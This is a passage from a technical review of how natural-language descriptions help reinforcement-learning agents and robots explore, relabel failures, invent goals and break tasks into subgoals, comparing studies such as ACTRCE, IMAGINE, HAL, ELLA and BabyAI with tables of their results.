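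Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) measures how pretraining affects transfer for a robot that folds laundry. Without pretraining, the robot succeeded 96% of the time in the environments used for fine-tuning, but only 14% of the time elsewhere. Its success rate elsewhere rose to 90% with 12% of the pretraining data and to 100% with all the data. In a larger test in unseen homes, the robot folded 778 of 785 garments. Every attempt was at the same task, so these results do not show whether the robot can follow varied commands.

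Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) did test varied commands in *π0.7*. Their robots followed sequences of three to six instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, significantly better than with the company's earlier models. A policy that copies recordings can learn to ignore the instruction and repeat whatever usually happens in a scene. To check for this, the researchers told the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the training recordings showed only the opposite. The new policy also did this significantly better than the earlier models. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* also follows instructions in unseen environments, and its success there improved with stronger pretraining.

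In Fu's tests, unlike these, the robot often had to find an object or room in an unfamiliar house. Black and colleagues expect that more memory would help π0.5 with tasks involving several rooms. π0.7 can use up to six past images from each camera, taken a second apart, but that is still too few to cover a walk through a house.

Recent policies can also be unreliable. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, studied a policy built on π0.5 that won a 2025 challenge with 50 simulated household tasks. Its overall success rate was low, and its scores on some tasks changed by more than 27% when the researchers reran the same published policy. Failed grasps were the most common error. The robot also sometimes mixed up its tasks, and once carried a shoe to the kitchen and put it in the fridge.

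A robot can understand the goal and still fail to grasp an object, and practice with a reward can help correct this. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, found that pretrained policies were not reliable enough for practical use. They improved the policies with reinforcement learning, and after an average of 19 minutes of robot data, the robot succeeded in 30 out of 30 attempts at every task they tested. Starting from a pretrained policy probably also avoids the problem Fu's DQN had, because a robot that already succeeds occasionally can find the reward. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning because pretrained policies often struggle to adapt to new tasks.

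The reward for this practice can be a learned model. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), a robot that had put a toy giraffe beside a bowl learned to put it inside the bowl after fine-tuning with such a reward. The practice can also take place outside the owner's home. π0.7 learned partly from recordings of earlier robots that had trained with rewards, and it did worse when Ai and colleagues left all recordings of earlier policies out of its training data.

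## Can descriptions in words guide exploration?

The agents of 2019 had no pretrained policy, so they usually started with random actions and almost always failed at first. Several research groups used descriptions in words to make these early attempts more useful. Some described what a failed attempt had achieved, so that the agent could still learn from it. Others gave the agent a bonus for reaching situations with an unfamiliar description.

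### Learning from the wrong object

Suppose an agent gets the instruction "fetch the red key", wanders for 12 steps and picks up a blue ball. Every reward in the episode is 0, so an ordinary learner gains very little from it. Hindsight relabelling stores the episode twice, once unchanged and once with the instruction replaced by "pick up the blue ball" and the last reward changed to 1.

The second copy is valid because the environment would have responded to those actions the same way under any instruction. Q-learning can therefore update its action values for the new instruction, whichever instruction the agent was following when it acted. The agent learns how to approach and pick up an object, and much of that also applies to the red key.

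Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the technique in 2017 as hindsight experience replay, and it is still in use, for example in *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026). The goals in their robot tasks were positions, so if a robot pushed a block to the wrong place, that place could serve as the new goal. When goals are sentences, a person or a program has to write a new sentence that describes what the agent did.

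### A teacher that describes the result

*ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gave this job to a "teacher", a program that read the true state of the game. If the instruction was "Go to the armor" and the agent reached a blue torch, the teacher supplied "Go to blue torch" with a reward of 1. It also supplied a description of something the agent had not reached, with a reward of 0. Chan and colleagues found these negative examples necessary. Without them, the agent could probably have earned its rewards by walking to any object and ignoring the instruction.

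They tested the method in ViZDoom, a 3D environment built on the shooting game Doom, and compared it with a DQN that had no teacher. In a room with five objects, the DQN succeeded in 73% of episodes after 16 million frames and the agent with a teacher in 83%. In a larger room with seven objects, the figures were 8% and 80%. Relabelling therefore helped most where the DQN had hardly any successes to learn from. The agent with a teacher also followed 76% of instructions left out of training. Each of these averages comes from only two training runs.

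When the teacher gave descriptions only during the first 1% of training, the agent still reached 73% in the room with seven objects.

Describing mistakes also helped. In a grid with coloured goal squares and six squares of deadly lava, agents reached the right goal about 80% of the time if the teacher's descriptions included "Reach red lava", and 63% of the time if the descriptions never mentioned lava. Rewarding an agent for walking into lava under that instruction can help it reach goals because the movements are the same. Chan and colleagues confirmed this by first training agents only on descriptions of undesirable results. Those agents later learned to reach the goals much faster than agents without this training.

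### An agent that writes its own descriptions

A program like this teacher has to be written for each environment. Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019), in *HIGhER*, had the agent learn to write the descriptions from its own successes. If the instruction was "Fetch a tiny light blue ball" and the agent received its reward, then the instruction must correctly describe what it picked up. Training works as follows:

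1. After a success, the software saves the final state together with the instruction.
2. A second network trains on these pairs to produce the instruction from the state.
3. After a failure, this network describes the final state, and the software stores the episode again under the new instruction.

The agent moved around a 10 by 10 grid with ten objects, which differed in type, colour, shade and size. An episode ended after 40 steps or when the agent picked up an object. After 5 million steps, a DQN without relabelling succeeded about 10% of the time, close to chance. The agent that wrote its own descriptions did nearly as well as an agent for which a program relabelled every failure correctly.

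When the network began relabelling, after 1,000 successes, only about 20% of its descriptions were correct, and this rose to 78% by the end. To test how much such errors matter, Cideron and colleagues corrupted the perfect descriptions. When each of the four attributes had a 50% chance of being wrong, only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the descriptions were entirely correct. The agent still performed 80% as well as with perfect descriptions. One likely reason is that the errors vary from episode to episode, while the correct words keep recurring with the same objects. Also, fewer than two attributes were enough, on average, to single out the right object.

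The method may still need some outside help. The paper describes giving relabelled episodes a positive reward, but its pseudocode recalculates the reward under the new instruction, which requires something that can judge whether the episode satisfies that instruction. *ETHER* (2023), which restates the algorithm, allows either a learned reward function or an oracle (a source that is always right).

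The method also depends on the agent succeeding by chance early in training. An agent that grabs one of ten objects at random is right about once in ten attempts, so it soon collects 1,000 successes. In Montezuma's Revenge, pressing buttons at random almost never gets the player to the first key, so the network would have had almost no successes to learn from.

### Inventing new goals

Relabelling uses whatever the agent happens to do, but it does not give the agent anything new to try. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, an agent that makes up its own goals by recombining phrases.

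The agent acts in Playground, a two-dimensional simulated world where each scene contains three objects, such as a dog, a cactus and a sofa. It can move, grasp things and make living things grow by bringing them supplies. It receives a list of the objects' properties, so it does not have to recognise them in an image. After each episode, a program acting as a parent describes everything the agent achieved, as in "you grasp red cat", and the agent adds these descriptions to its list of possible goals.

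The agent invents goals by looking for sentences that differ by one word. If it knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. If it also knows "grasp green tree", it can try to "grow green tree".

No one tells the agent whether it has achieved an invented goal, so it needs its own reward function. It trains a classifier on final states, with the parent's descriptions as positive examples and all other known goals as negative ones. The negative examples are valid because the parent mentions every known goal that the agent achieved. The agent uses the classifier to reward itself for achieving invented goals and to choose substitute goals for hindsight relabelling.

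The parent never mentioned 64 of the 256 achievable goals. Agents that invented goals succeeded at these 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that did not. Both kinds succeeded about 95% of the time at the goals the parent did mention.

Growing plants is the most instructive case. The parent described growing animals, which accept food or water, but never growing plants, which need water. Before inventing goals, agents brought plants food and water equally often. However, their classifiers rewarded them only when they brought water, presumably because growth looks the same in plants and animals. With practice, the agents brought water more often. This supports Fu's argument that a reward can carry over to a new situation where a policy fails, although here the parent made success easier by placing water in the scene whenever an agent chose to grow a plant.

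Word swapping could add 136 sentences to the parent's. Of these, 56 were among the 64 unmentioned goals, but others were nonsense, such as "go left right" and "grow red lamp". Agents trying to grow furniture carried supplies to it, which Colas and colleagues liken to a child trying to feed a doll. The method could not invent any goal with the word "flower", because the parent had never used that word.

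The benefit of inventing goals also depended on how the policy processed the scene. The successful version applied the same small network to each object separately. A version that processed the whole scene at once achieved 15% of the unmentioned goals with invention and 17% without. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) notes that the sentences follow fixed patterns, so the agent cannot be called fully proficient in language. Colas and colleagues deliberately avoided pretrained language models, which later agents used to propose goals.

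### A bonus for unfamiliar descriptions

Another way to encourage exploration is to give a bonus for novelty, like the one for unfamiliar screens in Montezuma's Revenge. A simple version gives a bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit to a state, but it is hard to decide what counts as the same state. If an agent looks at a bedroom from 400 slightly different angles, each image is new, and the agent can get a bonus of 1 every time. If visits are counted by the description "you can see a bed" instead, the bonus for the 400th look is only 0.05, and the agent does better to go elsewhere.

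Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, added descriptions to two existing exploration methods. The first, NovelD, gives a bonus for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one:

bonus = max(N(new state) − αN(old state), 0)

N measures novelty, and the agent gets the bonus only the first time it reaches a state in an episode. With α = 0.5, moving from a state with novelty 0.2 to one with novelty 0.9 gives a bonus of 0.8. To estimate N, one network is trained to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. Its errors are small for states it has often trained on and large for new ones. The language version, L-NovelD, adds a second bonus that applies the same formula to descriptions.

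In the second method, AMIGo, a teacher network sets goals for the agent. AMIGo's goals are positions on the map, while L-AMIGo's are descriptions that the agent has come across before. The teacher gains 0.7 if the agent takes longer than a threshold to reach the goal, and loses 0.3 if the agent gets there sooner or never does. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so the teacher has to keep finding harder goals that the agent can still reach. In one task, the teacher started with "open the door", moved on to picking up keys and ended with "pick up the ball", which was the task itself.

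The researchers used 13 tasks. Six came from MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles, where a program issued messages such as "go to the red door" when the agent had done so. The other seven came from MiniHack, based on the dungeon game NetHack, which has its own messages. Most messages, such as "That is a silly thing to zap", were useless. In one MiniHack task, agents saw about 60 different messages but needed only 5 to 10 of them.

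| Method | Positions or states only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| AMIGo | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| NovelD | 0.41 | 0.76 |

These scores average the middle half of the training runs, and a perfect score is close to 1. The advantage generally grew with the size of the environment. In the smallest of three similar MiniGrid puzzles, NovelD scored 0.88 and L-NovelD 0.90, but in the largest, NovelD scored 0 and L-NovelD 0.88. A larger map has many more states but about the same list of possible messages.

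Agents given a fixed reward for every message, new or old, kept walking into the nearest wall or door to trigger an easy message and did worse than agents with no bonus.

Part of the gain in MiniGrid may have come from access to more information, because the original agents did not receive the messages as input. When Mu and colleagues gave the messages to all the agents, AMIGo's average score in MiniGrid rose from 0.62 to 0.88, close to L-AMIGo's 0.90, although L-AMIGo still learned faster or more steadily on some tasks. NovelD matched L-NovelD on every puzzle but one. MiniHack gives stronger evidence for the bonuses, because all the agents there received the messages from the start. L-AMIGo scored 0.81 to AMIGo's 0.53, and L-NovelD scored 0.65 to NovelD's 0.31.

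### Captions in three dimensions

*Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea in 3D worlds, where the image changes whenever the agent turns. A program with access to the simulator's state wrote captions such as "You are holding a helicopter. You can see a bed." The policy never received the captions, which were used only to calculate the bonus during training.

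One of their methods uses a pretrained language network to convert each caption into a list of numbers, which it stores in a memory that lasts for one episode. The bonus grows with the distance between the current list and the nearest ones in memory. Another version needs no captions and instead converts the camera image into a list of numbers with a network such as CLIP, which was trained to give matching photographs and captions similar lists.

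In a simulated city, agents had no task except to earn the bonus. Tam and colleagues divided the map into 1,024 squares, not all of them reachable, and counted how many an agent visited per episode:

| What the memory stored | Squares visited |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 60 |
| Features learned during training | 83 |
| Image features pretrained on object labels | 111 |
| Image features pretrained on captions | 153–162 |
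| Features of the program's captions | 225–241 |
| The agent's true position | 346–539 |

The captions nearly tripled coverage compared with the standard method, even though they did not reveal the agent's position. Using the position worked even better, as expected when the only goal is to cover ground.

In a simulated house, agents with either kind of language-based memory needed less training than the standard agent. They were 50 to 70% more efficient at lifting or placing objects, and 18 to 38% more efficient at finding a toy among several rooms. Image features pretrained on object labels helped with lifting and placing but made the search worse. This suggests that training on captions gives a network useful information about complex scenes, but the caption-trained and label-trained networks had also been trained on different photographs.

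### Was it the words that helped?

Several of these studies included a version with the meaning of the language removed or scrambled:

| Method | Change | Normal version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTRCE, one target | A code number for each instruction | 80% | 80% |
| ACTRCE, two targets | A code number for each instruction | 97% | 24% |
| IMAGINE | Random strings of words as invented goals | 76% | No significant gain over the 51% without invention |
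| L-AMIGo | A code number for each message | 0.84 | About 0.64 |
| L-NovelD | A code number for each message | 0.76 | No significant difference |
| Captioning bonus (Tam and colleagues) | Captions assigned to unrelated scenes | Better than the changed version | Failed at two of three tasks |

Replacing each description with a code number removes the words but keeps the grouping. If "go to the red door" becomes message 1, all situations with that description are still treated as the same. L-NovelD performed just as well with code numbers, so its gains came from the grouping and not from the content of the sentences.

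Tam and colleagues did the reverse with their captioning method, in which a network learns to describe what the agent sees and the agent gets a large bonus when the network predicts the caption badly. They grouped scenes by arbitrary visual features and gave each group a real caption, keeping each caption about as common as before. With these scrambled captions, the agent learned to lift objects faster than with an ordinary novelty bonus, but it failed to learn the putting and finding tasks. Having fewer categories was therefore not enough, and the categories had to correspond to things that mattered in the house.

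Using words instead of code numbers made a difference when the agent had to combine or follow descriptions. ACTRCE's two-target instructions, such as "Go to the red torch and Go to the pillar", reuse the same phrases in many pairs. An agent given a code number for each instruction has to learn each pair from scratch. L-AMIGo's agent also follows its goals, so learning to go to the yellow door may help it go to the red one. IMAGINE swaps words in its goals, which would be impossible with code numbers.

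When descriptions help mainly by grouping situations together, much of the credit belongs to the people who chose the groups. The MiniGrid program produced a message when the agent picked up a key or opened a door, and the tasks were made up of these same events. ACTRCE's teacher, IMAGINE's parent and the captions in the 3D worlds also came from programs with access to the true state. In writing these programs, the researchers had already decided which differences the agent could ignore. The image networks used by Tam and colleagues were an exception, because their categories came from captions that people had written for ordinary photographs. In the house, these networks worked about as well as the program's captions, and in the city they provided roughly half of the captions' improvement over the standard method.

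## Can language break a long task into subgoals?

Besides earning an agent a bonus, a description can serve as a step in a plan. In a two-level agent, the upper level chooses an instruction, such as "go to the chair", and the lower level carries it out with ordinary actions. After a few steps, the upper level chooses again based on the new situation. The planners built on abstract MDPs also worked in levels, but they relied on a designer's model of each subtask, while the agents in this section had to learn the subtasks.

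Working in levels makes the search much smaller. Suppose a task takes 20 pushes and the agent has 40 possible pushes at each step. That gives 40²⁰, or about 10³², possible sequences. If the upper level instead picks from 80 instructions that each last five pushes, it needs only four instructions, and there are 80⁴, or about 41 million, possible sequences. This helps only if the lower level can follow the instructions and the 80 include the ones the task needs.

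Sentences have two advantages over coordinates or code numbers as subgoals. "The chair is in the blue room" covers every position in the room, whereas a pair of coordinates covers only one. Sentences also share words, so skills learned for one instruction can carry over to another, as with ACTRCE's two-target instructions.

### Names without definitions

In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) gave their agent very little language. In a crafting game inspired by Minecraft, the agent collects materials and turns them into tools. For each task, the designer writes a policy sketch, an ordered list of subtask names. The sketch for getting a gem is "get wood, use workbench, get iron, use toolshed, use axe".

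At first, these names mean nothing to the agent. It creates a small neural network for each name and runs the networks in the order of the sketch. Each network chooses ordinary actions until it selects a special "stop" action, and then the next network takes over. The agent earns a reward only for completing the whole task.

The networks learn different skills because tasks share subtasks. The sketches for planks and sticks both start with "get wood", but the sketch for planks continues with "use toolshed" and the one for sticks with "use workbench". Since the same network runs first in both tasks, training favours collecting wood, which helps with both. Training starts with the shortest sketches, because a random agent almost never completes a task with four or five subtasks.

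| Agent | Tasks completed in training | New tasks, with a sketch | New tasks, without a sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network per subtask name | 89% | 77% | 76% |
| One network that reads the whole sketch | 49% | 1% | – |
| One network per task | 44% | – | 1% |
| Option-critic, which finds its own subtasks | 47% | – | 42% |

The new tasks had four subtasks each. Without a sketch, the agent had to find a suitable order by trial and error. The single network that read whole sketches had the same information as the best agent, so the advantage came from reusing a separate network for each subtask name. English played no part in this, since the designer could have called the subtasks "b1" and "b2" and obtained the same result.

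### A lower level that follows sentences

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a lower-level policy that takes whole sentences as input. In their method, HAL (Hierarchical Abstraction with Language), an agent moves five coloured balls around a simulated surface. At each step it picks a ball and pushes it in one of eight directions, which gives 40 possible actions.

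The lower level trains first, on 600 instructions about pairs of objects, such as getting a cyan ball behind a green one. Paraphrases and synonyms bring the total to more than 10,000 sentences. A program with access to the simulator's state gives a reward of 1 when a push makes the instruction true and 0 otherwise. The program also lists any other statements the push made true, which the agent uses for hindsight relabelling. Without relabelling, the lower level performed much worse.

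The upper level then learns which of 80 fixed sentences to issue, and the lower level gets five pushes to carry out each one. The same lower level was used for three tasks: satisfying ten relations between pairs of balls at once, lining the balls up by colour, and placing four balls around a fifth. Partial solutions earned no reward.

When the agents received the balls' positions, HAL solved all three tasks. A single-level DQN solved two, while HIRO and option-critic, which are also hierarchical, solved none. When the agents received images and had 800 possible pushes, HAL still learned all three, while the DQN made no progress. In three further tasks with cubes and cylinders, HAL's upper level had difficulty learning from images, so the researchers gave it the objects' true positions, colours and shapes.

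HAL had a large advantage in these comparisons because the other methods lacked the program that checked relations between objects, and the tasks were made up of such relations. For example, one of the ten conditions in the first task was that the red ball should be to the right of the purple one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions gave the agent a lot of ready-made structure.

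In tests of the lower level alone, they replaced each of the 600 instructions with a code number, and the agent did as well as with sentences, or better. When they then gave each instruction up to 20 unrelated but interchangeable codes, performance fell quickly because the agent had to learn every code separately. With sentences, however, adding paraphrases improved performance.

The researchers also compressed each sentence into a list of numbers from which a network could recover the original exactly. They measured how many instructions the agent completed in 100 pushes:

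| Input | Training instructions | New instructions | Training without "red" in the first half | New instructions with "red" in the first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 21.5 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 8.1 |
| Compressed sentences | 6.3 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 0.8 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the compositional structure of language, its way of building sentences from reusable parts, was critical. The poor training results with compressed sentences are weak evidence for this, because code numbers also lack that structure and still worked well for 600 instructions. The compressed sentences may just have been hard to learn from. The last column is better evidence, because the agent could follow many of these instructions only by reusing what it had learned about "red" from the second half of other sentences.

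The upper level treated the 80 sentences as 80 separate options and did not use their words, so it would have worked the same way if the options had been numbers. In one task, an upper level that generated its own sentences did about as well as one that chose from a fixed list.

### Bonuses for useful steps

A task such as "put the red ball next to the green key" requires picking up the ball and putting it down, as well as going to it. HAL's upper level can act only through its list of instructions, so it could not complete this task if the list contained only "go to" instructions. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) avoids this problem by keeping a single-level agent, which finds the missing steps itself, and using simple instructions only to add rewards.

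ELLA (Exploration through Learned Language Abstraction) uses two classifiers. The first trains in advance on labelled examples and detects when the agent has completed a simple instruction. The second learns during play which simple instructions matter for each task:

1. It starts by treating all of them as relevant.
2. When the agent completes a task, the software lists the simple instructions that it completed along the way.
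3. After another success at the same task, the software keeps only the instructions that appear on both lists. If the agent went to the red ball and a grey box the first time, and to the red ball and a blue door the second time, only "go to the red ball" remains.
4. The classifier trains on these lists, so it can also make predictions about other tasks.

The agent earns a bonus λ for completing a relevant instruction, at most once per episode. If it then completes the whole task, the software subtracts the bonuses, adjusted for discounting, from the final reward. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 on step 10 leads to a deduction of 0.5 / 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.61 on step 30. A successful episode therefore has the same discounted return as it would without bonuses.

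In a failed episode, the agent keeps its bonuses, because otherwise it could not learn from partial progress. To make sure that failing never pays more than succeeding, the researchers limit the size of the bonus:

λ < γᴴr / n

Here H is the maximum number of steps, r is the reward for succeeding on the last step, and n is the number of simple instructions. In a one-room task with H = 128, r = 2 and n = 36, the limit is about 0.015, although a quick success is worth almost 20. A designer who knows roughly how long a good solution takes can safely use a larger bonus.

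Mirchandani and colleagues sketch a proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged, but they assume success is certain whenever the task is solvable. If success depends partly on chance, the bonus can change the best policy, unlike the potential-based rewards in the shaping theorem. Suppose success is worth 10. A policy that succeeds half the time and earns no bonuses when it fails is worth 5 on average. Another policy succeeds 48% of the time and earns bonuses worth 1 in each failure, so it is worth 4.8 + 0.52 = 5.32. The agent would prefer this second policy, although it succeeds less often.

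The researchers tested ELLA on six tasks in BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with instructions built from templates. They compared it with LEARN, the action-counting method tested on Montezuma's Revenge, and with the same learner without bonuses.

| Task | Simple instructions | Effect of ELLA |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object next to another, one room | Go to | Faster learning |
| The same, two rooms | Go to | Faster learning, with a larger gain |
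| Unlock a door | Pick up | Faster learning |
| Open a door and pick up an object | Open, go to | Faster learning |
| A mixture of putting, opening and picking up | Go to | No gain |
| Two of these tasks in a given order | Go to | Slight gain |

ELLA did not help with the mixture of tasks because many of them need only one more action after the agent reaches the object. Earning the bonus was therefore about as hard as completing the task.

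The ordered tasks had more than 1.5 million possible instructions, so the agent rarely got the same one twice and could not narrow down its lists. But a version with perfect information about relevance did no better, so the noisy lists were probably not the main obstacle. The bonuses also ignored the order of the steps.

The first classifier trained on 15,000 labelled examples for each type of simple task, although 2,000 worked just as well. With only 100, it was 66% accurate and the agent's learning broke down. RIDE, a bonus that doesn't use language, also sped up learning on the ordered tasks by rewarding actions that noticeably change the agent's surroundings. Combining it with ELLA's bonus worked better still on those tasks, but not on unlocking doors. Mu and colleagues describe ELLA's improvement over RIDE as limited.

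### Learning to give orders from human players

The instructions in HAL and ELLA came from templates. *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) used instructions that people wrote freely while playing a strategy game in pairs. The instructor typed commands such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine". The executor controlled the units and had to follow the commands rather than try to win. The pairs played 5,392 games and produced about 76,000 instructions, about 51,000 of them unique.

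The researchers trained one network to imitate the instructors and another to imitate the executors. The best instructor network chose from the 500 most common commands, and the executor took the last five commands into account. The opponent in these tests was a network that imitated the players' actions without any instructions:

| What the executor receives | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 41.2% | 40.7% |
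| A code number for each instruction | 49.6% | 37.9% |
| The words, without their order | 54.2% | 33.9% |
| The words in order | 57.9% | 30.5% |

The remaining games were draws. About half of the 16.7-percentage-point improvement came from having instructions at all, and the other half from their words and word order. Word order distinguishes attacking a dragon with an archer from attacking an archer with a dragon. The version with code numbers also treated all rare instructions as the same "unknown" instruction, so it could learn little from much of what the players wrote.

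Sentences gave a larger advantage over code numbers as the list of commands grew. When the instructor network chose from 50 commands, it won 44.6% of games with code numbers and 47.8% with sentences. With 500 commands, the figures were 43.1% and 57.9%. The instructor still sometimes ordered an attack with units it did not have, and the executor sometimes acted without instructions.

### Keeping the meaning of words

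These networks only imitated people, so reinforcement learning should improve their play. But training both levels together can change what the words mean. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) illustrates this with a small game. The instructor sees a shape and sends either "push red" or "push blue", and both players earn a reward if the executor presses the right button for that shape. Suppose that at first the executor obeys 60% of the time and the instructor sends the right message only 30% of the time. Training then leads the instructor to always send the wrong message and the executor to always do the opposite of what it says. They earn the full reward even though "push red" now means "push blue".

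Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens in their simplified game whenever the two starting probabilities add up to less than 1. To prevent it, they train one executor with several instructors that have different tasks, so that no single pair can settle on a private code. In Hu's strategy game, this reduced the drift and sped up learning.

A simpler safeguard is to stop training the lower level, as HAL does. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023) combined this with free-form human language in a 3D world, where the agent had to find the right coloured key to reach an apple behind a gate. The upper level had to learn from both human instructions and rewards, as neither was enough alone. A single-level agent with the same human data learned the easy tasks but not the hard ones. On the hard tasks, the upper level often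 gave the instruction "Drop it", probably to correct the lower level when it had picked up the wrong object.

### Language or good subgoals?

All of these agents depended on people to identify useful subgoals, but in different ways:

| Method | What people supplied | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sketches | The order of the subtasks for each training task | How to carry out each subtask |
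| HAL | A program that describes scenes and checks instructions, and a list of instructions | How to follow instructions and which to issue |
| ELLA | Simple instructions, with examples of their completion | Which instructions matter, and how to do the whole task |
| Hu's strategy game | Thousands of games with written commands | How people give and follow commands |

Sketches take the least effort to write, but someone has to know how to break down each training task. ELLA's agent works out which steps matter, but only after it has succeeded at some tasks. Hu's method needs no list of subtasks from a designer, but it requires by far the most human effort.

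Much of the gain comes from the subgoals themselves. Jiang and colleagues also tried their method in the crafting game without sentences, using a separate network for each of fewer than 20 subtasks. It learned from much less experience than policy sketches did, but it had the advantage of a reward for completing each subtask. Words helped more when there were many instructions, when people phrased the same instruction in different ways, or when the agent had to follow a new combination. HAL's lower level and Hu's networks showed this pattern. ELLA's experiments don't show whether the wording itself helped, because they did not include a version that replaced the simple instructions with code numbers.

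*WayTrace* (2026) describes language subgoals as well established for robots that handle objects, although some navigation systems pass waypoints or learned features between the levels instead. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that people can read and correct language subgoals, but that the robot must reliably connect the words with what it sees. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), for example, each time the upper level issued "grasp the screw", the lower level failed to recognise the screw and picked up another object. The researchers therefore trained the lower level to accept other kinds of commands too, such as "move up and left".

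## What limited these methods?

These agents depended heavily on what researchers prepared. For each main system, the table shows who wrote the sentences, how much data linked those sentences to the world, what the researchers supplied in advance and whether they tested the system in a new environment.

| System | Who wrote the language | Paired data | Supplied in advance | New environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
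| Kuhlmann and colleagues, soccer advice | Researchers | 500 sentence pairs, for the translator only | Formal advice language, full game state | No |
| Branavan and colleagues, Civilization II | The game's publisher | None | Game state, simulator, features matching some words to actions | No |
| MacGlashan and colleagues, reward and punishment | A researcher | 7 commands with feedback | Predicates, reward templates, dynamics | Yes, 5 commands |
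| Arumugam and colleagues, hierarchical planner | People | 3,047 commands | Predicates, hierarchy, dynamics | Robot demonstration only |
| Williams and colleagues, grammar | People | About 2,000 commands with states | Predicates, starting dictionary | Robot demonstration only |
| Kaplan and colleagues, Atari | Researchers | 15,000 frames | Labelling program, walkthrough | Detector only, one room |
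| Goyal and colleagues, LEARN | People | 6,870 descriptions | Recordings of human play | New rooms, same game |
| Bahdanau and colleagues, AGILE | Template | Up to 130,000 end states | Program that generated end states | Changed physics only |
| Fu and colleagues, LC-RL | Template | 10 demonstrations for each of 1,004 tasks | Floor plans in training, labelled pixels | New houses |
| Zhou and Small, navigation | People | 7,189 routes in the full dataset, 3 descriptions each | Fixed viewpoints | New buildings |
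| Nair and colleagues, LOReL robot | People | About 1,600 descriptions | Pretrained sentence encoder | No |
| Colas and colleagues, IMAGINE | Template | Descriptions after every episode | Labelling program, object properties | New goals, same world |
| Jiang and colleagues, HAL | Template | 600 instructions, checked at every push | Checking program | New tasks, same world |
| Hu and colleagues, strategy game | People | 76,000 instructions | Recordings of human play | No |

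The data counts are in different units, and a labelled frame takes much less work to produce than a demonstration. Even so, the systems that started with the most knowledge used the smallest datasets. MacGlashan's robot, for example, needed only seven commands because it started with tests for colours and shapes.

Zhou and Small came closest to combining people's own wording, realistic images and unfamiliar buildings. But their agent moved only between fixed viewpoints, and it still failed about half the time after practising in those buildings.

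### Template sentences and human ones

Many of these agents never received a sentence written by an ordinary user. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, measured how much this matters. They trained agents in a simulated 3D room on template commands such as "Put a mug on the tray", then tested the agents on requests typed by people who wanted the same results, including "Keep the cup in atub" and "Place a toyvehicle on the bed". The templates contained 19 different words and the human requests 180.

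Each room held three movable objects and two places to put them, so a random choice was right 17% of the time.

| How the agent processed language | Template commands | Both nouns replaced by synonyms | Human requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, no pretraining | 99% | 3% | 36% |
| Word fragments, no pretraining | 98% | 10% | 42% |
| Word fragments, trained with typing errors | 97% | 13% | 56% |
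| BERT, outputs averaged | 99% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT with an extra trained layer | 99% | 47% | 43% |
| BERT with the extra layer, trained with typing errors | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| People following the requests | – | – | 69% |

Without pretraining, an agent that read whole words lost 63 percentage points when people wrote the commands. The best agent with BERT lost 28.

Pretraining helped a lot with synonyms, but on human requests the two BERT versions trained without typing errors did only slightly better than a network that read word fragments and had no pretraining. Fragments help because a network can find "toy" and "vehicle" inside "toyvehicle". Training with simulated typing errors, in which each character had a 1% chance of being replaced by a neighbouring key, helped even without BERT, so some of the apparent weakness in language understanding was a spelling problem.

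In a simpler task, the agent had to find and lift one of two objects, so chance was 50%. An agent that read whole words fell from 91% on template commands to 61% on human ones, while the best BERT agent fell from 93% to 76%. People scored 75%.

Hill and colleagues conclude that errors and ambiguity in the requests left their best agents little room to improve. Some writers had misidentified the object, and others wrote "Put a toy on the bed" when any of the objects could be a toy. The human scores are rough estimates because they come from five testers who were new to the game.

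The agents could follow new wording, but only for tasks they already knew. The putting task had ten kinds of movable object and two destinations. The method also required a hand-written reward function for each spatial relation. An agent that had learned only to put things down could not have followed "wipe the tray", even if BERT represented the word "wipe" well.

### The cost of learning one instruction

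Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, measured how much experience an agent needs to learn a simple instruction. Their grid puzzles have 19 levels of difficulty, and a hand-written program can demonstrate a solution to any of them. The researchers counted how many demonstrations, or how many episodes of trial and error, an agent needed to reach 99% success on six of the levels:

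| Task | Demonstrations (thousands) | Trial-and-error episodes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, among grey boxes | 8–12 | 16–17 |
| Go to the red ball, among varied objects | 50–62 | 261–334 |
| Go to a named object, one room | 149–193 | 903–1,114 |
| Pick up an object, sometimes identified by its location | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
| Put one object next to another | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |
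| Go to a named object, nine rooms | 341–409 | 816–1,964 |

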